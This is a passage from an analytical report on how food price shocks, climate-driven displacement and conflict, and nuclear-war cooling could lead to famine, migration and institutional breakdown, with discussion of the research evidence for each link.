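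That warning deserves some credit, but a threshold fitted to two peaks is weak evidence. A world price index also can't explain why governments fell in Tunisia and Egypt but not in many poorer countries that import their food. Egypt's government was selling a subsidised loaf for 5 piastres, the same price as in 1989, though other food had become much more expensive. Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur later showed from survey data that the Egyptian protesters were disproportionately middle class, so they were not mainly the people high food prices hurt most. In 2008 Egypt had bread shortages, deadly fights in the queues and riots in a textile town, yet President Mubarak stayed in power for almost three more years.

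Food prices were probably one of several stresses behind the Arab Spring, alongside unemployment, corruption and police abuse, and Bouazizi's death was the trigger. Nobody has shown convincingly how much food prices contributed. They are an even poorer explanation for why Libya, Yemen and Syria descended into civil war while Tunisia and Egypt did not.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine supplied about 16% of the world's maize exports, and the two countries together supplied 29% of the world's wheat exports. Food prices were already high because of bad weather in South America and strong Chinese demand for animal feed. The food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) peaked in March. That month, the FAO warned that prices could rise a further 8–22% and that 8–13 million more people could be undernourished in 2022–23.

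Instead, prices fell, and by December 2022 the index was slightly lower than a year earlier. A deal to let Ukrainian grain ships cross the Black Sea helped, but prices began falling before the first ship sailed in August, and Russia also had a record wheat harvest. WFP's *UN report* (2026), which summarises five UN agencies' annual hunger estimates, puts chronic undernourishment at 8.6% of humanity in 2022 and 7.8%, or about 645 million people, in 2025. The number of people in acute hunger, meaning immediate crisis, did reach a record 349 million in 2022, but Covid-19 and other wars had already pushed it up.

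### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 affected food differently, through the supply of fertiliser. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most cargo. The Gulf states export almost no grain, but the Middle East accounts for about a third of world exports of urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser. Urea prices roughly doubled within weeks. Yet more than a month into the crisis, wheat and maize prices had risen by only about 6%, and rice had become cheaper.

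Energy prices rose further later in the year. *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (World Bank, 2026) reports that Brent crude oil passed $110 a barrel in mid-October, and that liquefied natural gas in Europe and Asia had more than doubled in price by September. Food prices rose less. FAO (2026) puts its food price index for November at 132.0, up 5.4% in a year, and *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) notes that this is 17.6% below the March 2022 peak. The war was not the only cause of the increase, because a very strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather worldwide) damaged harvests and attacks disrupted grain shipments in the Black Sea.

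Some forecasts were too high and others too low. The April forecasts below come from two World Bank publications, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026) and *When risks stack up* (2026), and a news report, *World Bank forecasts 24% surge in energy prices in 2026* (2026). The later forecasts come from the World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026).

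| Expected price change in 2026 | April forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | +24% | +32% |
| Fertiliser | more than +30% | +14% |
| Food | +2.5% | +10% |

The April baseline was too optimistic in assuming that traffic through the strait would be close to normal by October. But the fertiliser price forecast was too pessimistic, even though the strait stayed largely shut. *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Gulf fertiliser shipments were still mostly halted after more than six months. By then the World Bank's fertiliser index had already lost all of its spring surge. China's decision in late May to lift its ban on urea exports probably helped lower prices, as did the end of the northern planting season.

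The effect on hunger is much less certain. In March the UN's World Food Programme (WFP, 2026) projected that almost 45 million more people could fall into acute hunger if the war lasted past the middle of the year and oil stayed above $100. In June it announced that this scenario was unfolding, based on an analysis of Somalia, Sri Lanka and Afghanistan. About 6 million more people in those countries may be unable to meet basic food needs, but this total comes from model estimates, and the Afghan figure also assumes a long closure of the border with Pakistan. The total of 266 million people in acute hunger that often appears in coverage of the war is for 2025 (allAfrica, *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People*, 2026), so it can't show how the war has affected hunger.

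The five UN agencies expect a smaller long-run effect. They project 510–520 million chronically hungry people in 2030, against 503 million without the war, but do not account for El Niño. Local effects can be far worse than these totals suggest. *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that sorghum and diesel prices in Sudan both more than doubled in a year. The fighting in Sudan and fuel costs linked to the Gulf conflict both contributed to the rise in sorghum prices.

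### Reserves, open trade and cash

Grain reserves can lower prices before any grain is released. In May 2008, the price of rice began to fall after news spread that Japan might sell the Philippines rice from its stockpile, although Japan had shipped nothing. Reserves probably also limited price rises in 2026, since wheat and rice stocks were comfortable when the strait closed. Arita and Glauber compare four episodes since 2006 and find that the largest and longest price rises came when several pressures coincided, including tight stocks in 2007–08. Four episodes are too few to isolate the effect of stocks, but the pattern is consistent with the theory that reserves limit price rises.

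Open trade lets a good harvest in one place make up for a bad one elsewhere. Brazil now accounts for about 60% of the world's soybean exports, and its farmers plant more within one or two seasons when prices rise. But trade is hard to keep open during a crisis, because each government gains from banning exports if the others don't retaliate. China was the obvious alternative supplier of fertiliser when the strait closed, but it had been restricting exports since 2021 for reasons unrelated to the Gulf.

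Among measures that help individual households, cash transfers have the best evidence. During floods in Bangladesh in 2020, the World Food Programme sent families about $53 each shortly before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating. In Ethiopia, Erwin Knippenberg and John Hoddinott found that a large programme of cash and food payments reduced the initial effect of drought on food security by 57%. Cash works well when shops have food that people can't afford, which was the problem in many countries in 2026. But it doesn't add to the world's grain supply, so if enough people receive it during a true shortage, higher prices will cancel part of the benefit.

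### Harvest failures in several regions at once

Reserves and trade are least useful when several major producers lose their harvests together. This has been rare, and losses in some regions usually coincide with gains in others. Weston Anderson and colleagues found in 2019 that the cycle of El Niño and La Niña was the only recurring climate pattern able to cause crop failures around the world in the same year, and that the largest such failure in modern records was in 1983.

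Warming makes joint crop failures more likely. In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, which supplied 87% of the world's maize exports, would all lose more than 10% of their production in the same year. The estimate was close to zero for today's climate, 7% a year with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. These figures leave out adaptation, such as breeding maize that tolerates heat, so they are probably too high. However, Kai Kornhuber and colleagues found in 2023 that climate and crop models underestimate how far yields fall when the jet stream gets stuck in a wavy pattern that brings extreme weather to several farming regions at once.

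The 2026 harvest was better than many people feared, despite the strong El Niño and expensive fertiliser. FAO expects world cereal production to total 3,000 million tonnes, only 1.7% less than the year before and slightly more than it expects the world to use in 2026/27. However, the World Bank expects rice production to fall for the first time in a decade. The danger for 2027 is greater because high input costs are already discouraging wheat planting in several major producing countries, and South Africa's maize area may shrink by about 10%.

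In the World Bank's adverse scenario for 2027, higher energy prices, more attacks on Black Sea shipping and a very strong El Niño push food prices 12% above the bank's main forecast and higher than in 2022. The bank also finds that price swings in one commodity spread more readily to others when markets are under stress, so estimates of these links from calm years will be too low for a crisis.

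## From climate shocks to displacement and violence

A failed harvest harms other countries by raising food prices. It can also drive people from their homes in the places where the crops failed, and may make violence more likely there. The evidence that climate shocks displace people is much stronger than the evidence that they cause armed conflict. Most people who move stay in their own country, and many of the poorest don't move at all.

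### Sudden disasters and slow change

The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, a Geneva organisation that tracks forced movement within countries, counted 45.8 million displacements by disasters in 2024 and 20.1 million by conflict and violence. Nearly all the disasters were weather-related, mainly storms and floods. The centre counts each move, so a person who flees two storms is counted twice, and it includes evacuations that last only a few days. The United States accounted for about 11 million of the disaster displacements, many of them evacuations ahead of hurricanes. Conflict causes most of the displacement that lasts. At the end of the year, 73.5 million people were still away from home because of conflict, and 9.8 million because of a disaster.

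Slow changes, such as rising heat, repeated drought and salt seeping into farmland, may matter more than floods. Their effect on migration is harder to measure because the people who leave look like any other migrants in search of work. Valerie Mueller, Clark Gray and Katrina Kosec reported in 2014 that flooding had little effect on long-term migration from villages in Pakistan over two decades, whereas unusual heat cut incomes on and off the farm, which led men to leave. One likely reason is that flood victims received relief, while people affected by heat did not.

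Most of this movement is internal, since a short move costs less, needs no visa and keeps people near their relatives. The invented drought at the start of this report, in which voters turn against newcomers from the country next door, therefore depends on the less common move across a border. A drought that only sends farmers to their own capital can strain housing and jobs there, but it can't set off a dispute about immigration in another country.

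### The Groundswell projections

The best-known projections of slow climate migration come from the World Bank's two *Groundswell* reports. The first, in 2018, covered three developing regions and projected up to 143 million climate migrants by 2050. The second, in 2021, covered six regions and raised the figure to 216 million, almost 3% of their projected population. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 86 million of them.

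The model divides each country into squares about 14 km across and estimates how attractive each one is to live in, based on past population shifts. Water shortages and falling crop yields make a square less attractive, and rising seas make some land uninhabitable. The researchers run the model to 2050 with and without future climate change and compare the two maps. If climate change would leave a farming district with 900,000 people in 2050 instead of 1 million, and a nearby city with 100,000 more, the model counts 100,000 climate migrants. It doesn't track individuals, so some of the 100,000 could be people who stayed in the city but would otherwise have moved to the district.

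The figure of 216 million is the top of the range in the most pessimistic of three scenarios, which combines very high greenhouse gas emissions with unequal development. Many climate researchers now think emissions that high are unlikely. With low emissions, the range starts at 44 million, about 80% below 216 million.

All 216 million people move within their own countries, because the model takes each country's total population from a separate projection and only moves people around inside it. Journalists and campaigners often present the figure as a forecast of 216 million "climate refugees", probably because "migrant" suggests a foreigner to readers in rich countries. Total climate migration could also be higher than 216 million, since the figure leaves out sudden disasters, rich countries and all moves abroad.

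### People who cannot leave

A bad harvest leaves people with less money to move. Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri compared 115 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that rising temperatures increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest ones. Hélène Benveniste, Michael Oppenheimer and Marc Fleurbaey projected in 2022 that climate change would cut emigration among the poorest people by more than 10% by 2100 in a medium scenario, and by up to 35% in a pessimistic one.

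Lack of even a small sum can keep poor people from migrating. In an experiment in Bangladesh, Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor rural households $8.50, about the price of a return bus ticket, if someone left to look for work during the hungry season before the harvest. The offer led 22% of the households to send a migrant who would otherwise have stayed. A later large-scale version of the scheme persuaded few extra people to go, so money is clearly not the only obstacle. Some people also stay because they want to, and migration statistics can't distinguish them from people who can't leave.

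In 2025 Benveniste, Peter Huybers and Jonathan Proctor found that the effect of weather on cross-border migration depends heavily on people's age and education. A small change in total migration can therefore combine larger changes in opposite directions, as some groups leave and others lose the means to leave.

Among very poor people, lost income can reduce migration, which makes that link in the earlier matrix negative. The number of migrants is then a bad measure of a drought's harm, because the fewest people may leave the worst-hit villages.

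### How a climate shock could lead to violence

The best-supported explanation is that crop failure lowers incomes, so a young man gives up less by joining an armed group and recruitment becomes easier. Harari and La Ferrara (2017), in *Conflict, Climate and Cells*, divided Africa into a grid and examined the timing of bad weather in each square between 1997 and 2011. Bad weather during the growing season of the local crops led to more conflict there, the effect persisted, and fighting spread to neighbouring squares. The timing suggests that crops are part of the explanation.

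A shock can also make people fight over the remaining land and water. Vanden Eynde and Vargas, in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict* (2025), treat this as a separate motive, since a herder who raids a greener pasture wants the pasture, not a wage. Much of the evidence comes from places in Africa where farmers and herders share land. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, cites a finding that a 1°C rise in temperature makes conflict 54% more likely where the two groups overlap and 17% more likely elsewhere. But scarcity does not explain all such violence. In some dry regions, cattle raids are more common when it rains, because the animals are healthier, the vegetation hides the raiders and the rain washes away their tracks. Nor does scarcity always lead to fighting, as countries that share a river usually negotiate over it.

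A third possibility is that the shock weakens the state. Tax revenue falls just as more people need help, and rebels see a chance. In *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) compared local and national measures of wealth across Africa in 1989–2019, and found that higher national income greatly reduces the conflict risk from climate shocks. That fits the idea that the risk depends on what governments can afford to do, although rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

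Finally, heat may make people more aggressive. Koubi describes an analysis of 38,870 American baseball games, which found that pitchers hit batters with the ball more often on hot days. In a laboratory experiment in Nairobi and Berkeley, heat made participants from politically disadvantaged groups in Nairobi more willing to destroy other players' winnings. These results are good evidence about individual aggression, but not about whether heat makes civil wars more likely.

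### The falling estimates

It is tempting to compare hot countries with cool ones, but Nigeria and South Africa differ in far more than their climates. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Climate and Conflict*, therefore accepted only studies that compare a place with itself at different times. The basic model is:

conflict in place i in year t = β × temperature in place i in year t + constant for place i + constant for year t + error

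The constant for each place absorbs its lasting characteristics, such as its colonial history, and the constant for each year absorbs events that affected every place at once, such as the end of the Cold War. β then measures whether a place has more conflict in years that are hot by its own standards. A heatwave might bring forward a fight that would have happened anyway, so where possible they added the effect of the previous year's weather to that of the current year's. If heat changed only the timing of fights, the two effects would cancel out.

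Across 55 studies, a rise in temperature of one standard deviation increased conflict between groups by 11.3% and violence between individuals by 2.4%. A standard deviation is a typical swing from a place's own average. For an African country, that swing is about 0.4°C over a year. Koubi reports a figure of 14% from the 2013 version of this work as the effect of a 1°C rise, but it is also per standard deviation. The percentages are relative, so if a country has a 5% chance of conflict in a normal year, an 11.3% increase raises it to about 5.6%.

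In 2024 the same three economists and Joel Ferguson repeated the exercise with 80 studies. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* still finds that extreme climate goes with more conflict, but the average effects are smaller. *Does climate change cause conflict* (2025), from the development research centre IGC, puts the new estimate for group violence at about 2.5%, which would raise the 5% chance to only 5.1%. March 2025 slides on the update by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues give a median of 5% across 47 studies of group conflict. The gap may arise because a median treats every study equally, whereas a pooled average usually gives precise studies more weight. The lower figure matches the projection in *Climate change and conflict*, a column about the update in which Burke, Hsiang and Miguel expect the average change in climate by 2050 to increase group conflict by 4.9–9.8%,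 or two to four times 2.45%.

Part of the fall is probably due to selective publication in the field's early years. Suppose the true effect is a 3% increase and a typical study measures it with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Such a study finds a statistically significant increase only if its estimate exceeds about 5.9%, and estimates above that threshold average about 7.5%. If journals prefer significant results, the first studies published on a question will therefore exaggerate the effect. Small or null results become easier to publish once the question is well known, so later studies will pull the average down.

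Changes in method may also have contributed. Newer studies often compare small grid squares instead of whole countries. When fighting spills from a hot square into the next one, as Harari and La Ferrara found it does, the neighbouring square is no longer a fair comparison and the estimated effect is too low. According to the 2025 slides, studies that cover longer periods and allow for more years of delay tend to find larger effects. The true figure could therefore be somewhat above 2.5%, but the original 11.3% now looks much too high.

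All these estimates are based mainly on short-term changes in weather, whereas global warming is a slow rise in average temperature. Burke and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the method works worst for slow changes, because a society changes so much in a century that it can hardly be compared with its earlier self. People may adapt to gradual warming, or the damage may accumulate.

### El Niño and armed conflict from 1950 to 2023

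El Niño is a cleaner test than ordinary weather because it changes rainfall on several continents at once and no local war can influence it. Solomon Hsiang and colleagues conducted the first well-known study of this kind, which Akst reported in *Climate Stirs Civil Conflict* (2011). They found more political violence in the tropics in El Niño years than in years of La Niña, the opposite, cool phase. They estimated that the cycle could have influenced up to 20% of civil conflicts in the affected regions between 1950 and 2004.

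In May 2026 Tyler Bagwell, Sylvia Dee and colleagues published a more detailed study, *Global and Regional Climate Modes Modulate Armed Conflict Risk*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They located more than 500 outbreaks of armed conflict from 1950 to 2023. Student researchers read news reports in several languages to find each location, which could take an hour per conflict, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. These locations let the team separate places where El Niño brings drought from places where it brings rain.

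Conflict was more likely during El Niño, mainly in places that dry out. The study found no credible effect in places that get wetter. El Niño can also raise world food prices, which would affect wet and dry places alike, so if prices were the whole explanation, conflict should have risen in both.

The evidence on thresholds is weaker than some coverage suggests. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that violence becomes more likely only after drought passes certain thresholds. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in WashU's *Diana O’Brien Co-Authors a New Article in Proceedings of the National Academy*, risk doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly El Niño affects a place, and the evidence for a threshold depends on the size of the areas compared. The abstract gives no level of drought at which the danger begins. A threshold may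 exist, but this evidence doesn't justify building a warning system around one.

The study also found more conflict in the Horn of Africa and South-East Asia during both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar shift back and forth in sea temperatures. Forecasters can predict both this cycle and El Niño months ahead, so governments could send aid to the places at risk before the rains fail. A single event, such as the very strong El Niño of 2026, cannot confirm or refute a change in the probability of conflict, however much violence follows it.

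### What eleven experts concluded

By the late 2010s, researchers on climate and conflict had been disagreeing in print for a decade. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues recruited eleven of the most cited researchers, including Marshall Burke and his frequent critic Halvard Buhaug. Each gave a structured interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries.

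The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the previous century, and all of them accepted that 10% was possible. When they ranked 16 causes of conflict by influence, they put climate near the bottom, well behind low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. They were more uncertain about climate's influence than about that of any other cause.

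On average, the experts thought climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C, assuming societies otherwise stayed as they are now. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. These numbers are the judgements of eleven experts who had read much the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent findings would be. Still, the agreement shows that the two sides were closer than their published arguments implied. The experts disagreed much more about how climate affects conflict than about whether it does, and they had low confidence in every mechanism.

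### Objections and replies

Many critics think researchers have looked for climate conflict mostly in places that already had conflict. In 2018 Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide and colleagues showed that the literature concentrates on violent countries and on places convenient for English-speaking researchers, more than on the places most exposed to climate change. Mach and colleagues also note that researchers have neglected societies that stayed peaceful under climatic stress. This is a serious problem for case studies, but less so for studies that cover every grid square of a continent, since those include the peaceful squares. Even then, a result from Africa might not apply to South America.

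Buhaug and 25 other researchers made a related criticism of the 2013 meta-analysis, arguing that it combined very different kinds of violence, treated studies of the same wars as independent, and drew on an unrepresentative set of studies. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel defended their work in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014). The 2015 version reports violence between individuals separately from violence between groups, but the group category still includes everything from riots to civil war.

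Publication bias is harder to deal with. In their 2015 review, Burke and colleagues reanalysed 24 studies with one standard model, and other researchers did the same for five more, so that nobody could choose the version with the most striking result. This helps with selective reporting within a study but can't recover studies that were never published. The drop from 11.3% to about 2.5% suggests that the critics were right about the size of the effect, but an effect still appeared in a much larger sample, which counts against the view that it was an illusion.

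Other critics argue that politics matters far more than climate, which hardly anyone now disputes. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, which uses a worldwide model for 2000–2015, also finds that stable background conditions matter most and unusual weather comes second. Burke and colleagues compare climate to rain on a road, which makes accidents more frequent even though drivers cause nearly all of them. They also warn against a statistical mistake that makes climate look less important than it is. If drought leads to war by making people poor, a researcher who compares only equally poor places removes the effect they are trying to measure.

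The argument about politics is stronger when applied to policy. Justin Mankin, who co-wrote the 2026 El Niño study, told Inside Climate News that describing climate as a security problem invites military responses to failures of development and government. A government that mismanaged the water supply can also benefit from blaming the weather.

### Where the effect appears

Climate raises the risk of conflict mainly in places that are both vulnerable to extreme weather and already prone to violence, according to Buhaug, von Uexkull and Schvitz (2026), in *Evidence, pathways, and knowledge gaps*. The typical case is a poor region that depends on rain-fed crops or herding, under a government that is weak or excludes some ethnic groups. Xie, Hao and colleagues, in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, add a lack of wells, dams and irrigation to these conditions. They also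 find that drought has a stronger effect on riots and communal violence than on large civil wars, and is less likely to lead to wars between states. This is an important limit on the catastrophic risk from climate-related conflict, because the kinds of violence that climate affects most kill the fewest people.

When a flood or storm hurts armed groups, they tend to fight less in the short term. Violence tends to increase when a disaster weakens the government or makes it easier for rebels to recruit. The same cyclone could therefore reduce fighting in one war and increase it in a neighbouring one, which is one reason average effects look small.

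If poverty and exclusion are part of the cause, policies that protect incomes should weaken the link, and several studies suggest they do. After India guaranteed paid work to rural households, poor monsoons had less effect on the Maoist insurgency. Rainfall also had less effect on violence in irrigated parts of Indonesia. In Mexico, a cash transfer programme reduced the effect of heat on murders, though within five years the effect had returned to its original level. Clashes between farmers and herders in Africa are less sensitive to rainfall where herders have more political representation. Vanden Eynde and Vargas warn that insurance for herders could increase violence if it frees them to raid in good years.

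Conflict also makes countries poorer, which leaves them more exposed to the next shock. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high emissions could raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points. About 82% of that estimated increase would come from conflict and weak growth making each other worse. Without this feedback, the increase would be only about 0.9 points. The 95% interval for the total is wide, from 0.2 to 13.0 points, which is unsurprising for a system with strong feedback.

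## From nuclear war to famine, flight and institutional breakdown

Droughts may slightly raise the risk of war, but a nuclear war could cause a climate shock far worse than any drought. If it did, hunger would probably kill many more people than the bombs. Researchers have modelled the physical steps from burning cities to failed harvests in some detail, but they disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. They know very little about what hungry people and their governments would do.

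### From burning cities to lost calories

Nuclear explosions over a city start fires across a wide area, and these may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries smoke upwards. The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that gets high enough warms the air around it and rises into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that 37% of the soot in the stratosphere would remain after 8.7 years. At that rate, more than half would remain after five years.

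Smoke from huge wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way and lasted for many months. Those fires lifted at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, so they support the mechanism but don't test it on the scale of a nuclear war.

With less sunlight, the surface cools and rainfall declines. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues fed climate simulations of six nuclear wars into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Sea catches fall less but supply too few calories to make up the loss.

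The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the last, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and China is also attacked. A 15-kiloton weapon is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 9 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 18 |
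| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 15 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 16 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 15 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 15 |

The cooling does the most damage far from the equator, where crops are already close to their cold limit. The countries that fight may therefore lose less food to it than countries that stay out. With 27 million tonnes of soot, China's food supply falls by about 60%, while India's hardly changes and Pakistan's rises. (These figures leave out the damage from the bombs themselves.)

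### What the famine totals assume

The model adds up the food in each country, calculates how many people that food could supply with 1,911 calories a day, and counts everyone else as starving, without simulating their deaths. The totals therefore depend heavily on how people use the food.

The most important assumption is that all international food trade stops. Even without a war, halting trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of the population, or roughly 350 million people, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war scenario, which also assumes that people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. The world as a whole still has enough food in that scenario, so the famine results from how food is divided between countries.

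If countries shared all their food equally, everyone could eat after the war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot without any other change. After the 16-million-tonne war, households would also have to halve the 20% of food they waste. If no food were wasted and people ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough even after the 47-million-tonne war. No amount of sharing would be enough after the largest war. That war would cut the food supply by 77%, to about 650 calories a day for each member of the pre-war population, which could keep at most a third of them alive.

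Whether farmers keep feeding livestock matters most in countries that grow a lot of animal feed. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the American food supply falls by 46% if farmers feed their animals as usual, but by only 0.5% if people eat half of the feed. As a partial precedent, New England farmers sold livestock they couldn't feed after the eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined their harvests. Eating all the food that households would otherwise waste helps less, lowering the number of starving people after the largest war from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

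Other omissions bias the totals in both directions. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would make the famine worse. It also leaves out factors that would ease the famine, namely farmers switching to hardier crops, new sources of food and the smaller number of people left to feed.

### The dispute over soot

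Everything above depends on soot reaching the stratosphere. Mills and colleagues estimate that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons could put about 5 million tonnes of soot there. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a similar war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) and found that most of the soot stays low enough for the weather to remove it. Their results imply that only about 6%, or 0.2 million tonnes, reaches the stratosphere. This is a twenty-fifth of Mills and colleagues' estimate and too little for a nuclear winter.

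*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) traces the disagreement mainly to choices about how much burnable material the city contains and how the soot enters the climate model. The Los Alamos team based its simulated fire on a suburban part of Atlanta. Critics replied that crowded cities in India and Pakistan hold more fuel, and that a firestorm would lift the smoke higher.

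Moisture is another point of dispute. When water vapour condenses in a plume, it releases heat that pushes the smoke upwards. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that this heat makes a firestorm's smoke rise much higher, and criticised the Los Alamos study for leaving it out. The objection is serious, but moisture can also produce rain that washes the soot out. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes this removal by rain as a major unknown.

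Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross suspects the laboratories' motives, because a nuclear winter would make an American first strike self-defeating. But Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, sees problems on both sides. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the Los Alamos results, because the data and code are hard to obtain, while most of the alarming studies come from a small group of researchers and reuse the same few simulations. According to Jehn, published estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from too poorly to cause a nuclear winter to well enough to guarantee one.

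The Los Alamos result concerns 100 small weapons and provides little evidence about the effects of thousands of larger ones. It doesn't justify dismissing nuclear winter altogether, although people often cite it for that purpose.

### The National Academies and the United Nations panel

The National Academies committee did not rank the rival soot studies, do its own modelling or consider radioactive fallout. It judged that researchers can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere. Estimates are less reliable for how the weapons would be used, how the fires would burn, and how ecosystems and society would respond. Because each step adds uncertainty, the committee concluded that nobody can yet work out the precise consequences of any given war.

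The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest war, because the committee assumes that countries would use about 50% of their stockpiles. It also wants future scenarios to include a realistic share of targets outside cities, which would probably produce less soot. Its main recommendation is that several research groups run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Jehn reports that no such comparison exists yet.

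Modelling in 2026 has added detail but has not resolved the dispute. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports on simulations that Zhihong Zhuo presented in May. They suggest that a small war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer at least as much as a larger war further north, exposing people around the world to more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), a study from August, examines the resulting harm to health, but it relies on existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, so it can't test whether that much soot would rise.

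The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel's mandate covers "societal consequences" as well as physical effects, over periods from days to decades. The panel met in Geneva in September 2026 and should report in 2027. Ross notes that the UN last did such a study in 1988.

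### Flight, closed borders and loss of government

Researchers have modelled parts of the economic response. Jehn cites simulations in which even a smaller nuclear war severely disrupts the food trade. In others, losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies cuts harvests by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cooling. Whether governments would ban exports, as many did in 2007–08, is a political question. Jehn says hardly anyone has studied how to keep trade going after a nuclear war.

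Migration is almost absent from the models. Xia and colleagues devote one sentence to it, predicting that refugees from Asia and elsewhere would probably try to reach Australia and New Zealand, which would keep much more of their food supply than most countries. The National Academies describe what might happen to people who flee bombed areas, but give no numbers. Host communities might resent the strain on food and housing, or shun the newcomers for fear of radiation, and violence could then force the newcomers to flee again. If farm workers are among those who leave, fewer people will be left to plant and harvest, which would reduce the food supply and perhaps cause more flight.

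It is less clear that famine in distant countries would cause mass migration across borders. Very poor people often can't afford to leave after a bad harvest, and people close to starvation can't walk far. Governments short of food would also have a strong reason to close their borders. Many people would probably die near home or in camps inside their own countries.

The survival of governments matters because the famine totals are calculated as if each country distributed its food almost perfectly. If a government can't collect grain or guard its warehouses, more people will starve from the same harvest. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable conditions. But the survivors would come disproportionately from the countryside and would lack some key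 industrial and technical skills. The Office said recovery would depend partly on whether they could organise themselves, which crop and climate models can't predict.

Past episodes of sudden cooling offer some guide to how societies would cope after a nuclear war. Peter Peregrine studied societies that lived through the cooling that followed volcanic eruptions in the sixth century, and concluded that those with broader political participation were more resilient. However, none of those societies had just lost its major cities, and most of their people grew their own food. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel and lorries, so it might do much worse.

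Further war is plausible, but nobody has modelled it as a consequence of the famine. China, which has nuclear weapons, could lose more than half its food because of a war between two of its neighbours, and it might use threats to obtain grain. But hunger and fuel shortages would make it harder to keep an army fighting, and a country that needs imports has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever still sells food. Ordinary droughts rarely lead to wars between states, but they are too mild to show what would happen after a loss this large.

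Existing economic models can't easily fill these gaps. The National Academies explain that most models assume markets stay close to equilibrium and people adjust gradually. A nuclear war would destroy infrastructure, displace workers and stop trade within days, and there is no comparable event to test a model against.

### Resilient foods and continued trade

The more hopeful estimates come from assuming that people adapt. Jehn describes a 2024 study in which Morgan Rivers and colleagues conclude that continued trade, combined with a rapid expansion of "resilient foods", could prevent many and possibly all of the famine deaths. Resilient foods can still be produced when ordinary harvests fail, and the options include moving hardy crops to warmer regions, building simple greenhouses, farming seaweed, and growing edible microbes in industrial tanks.

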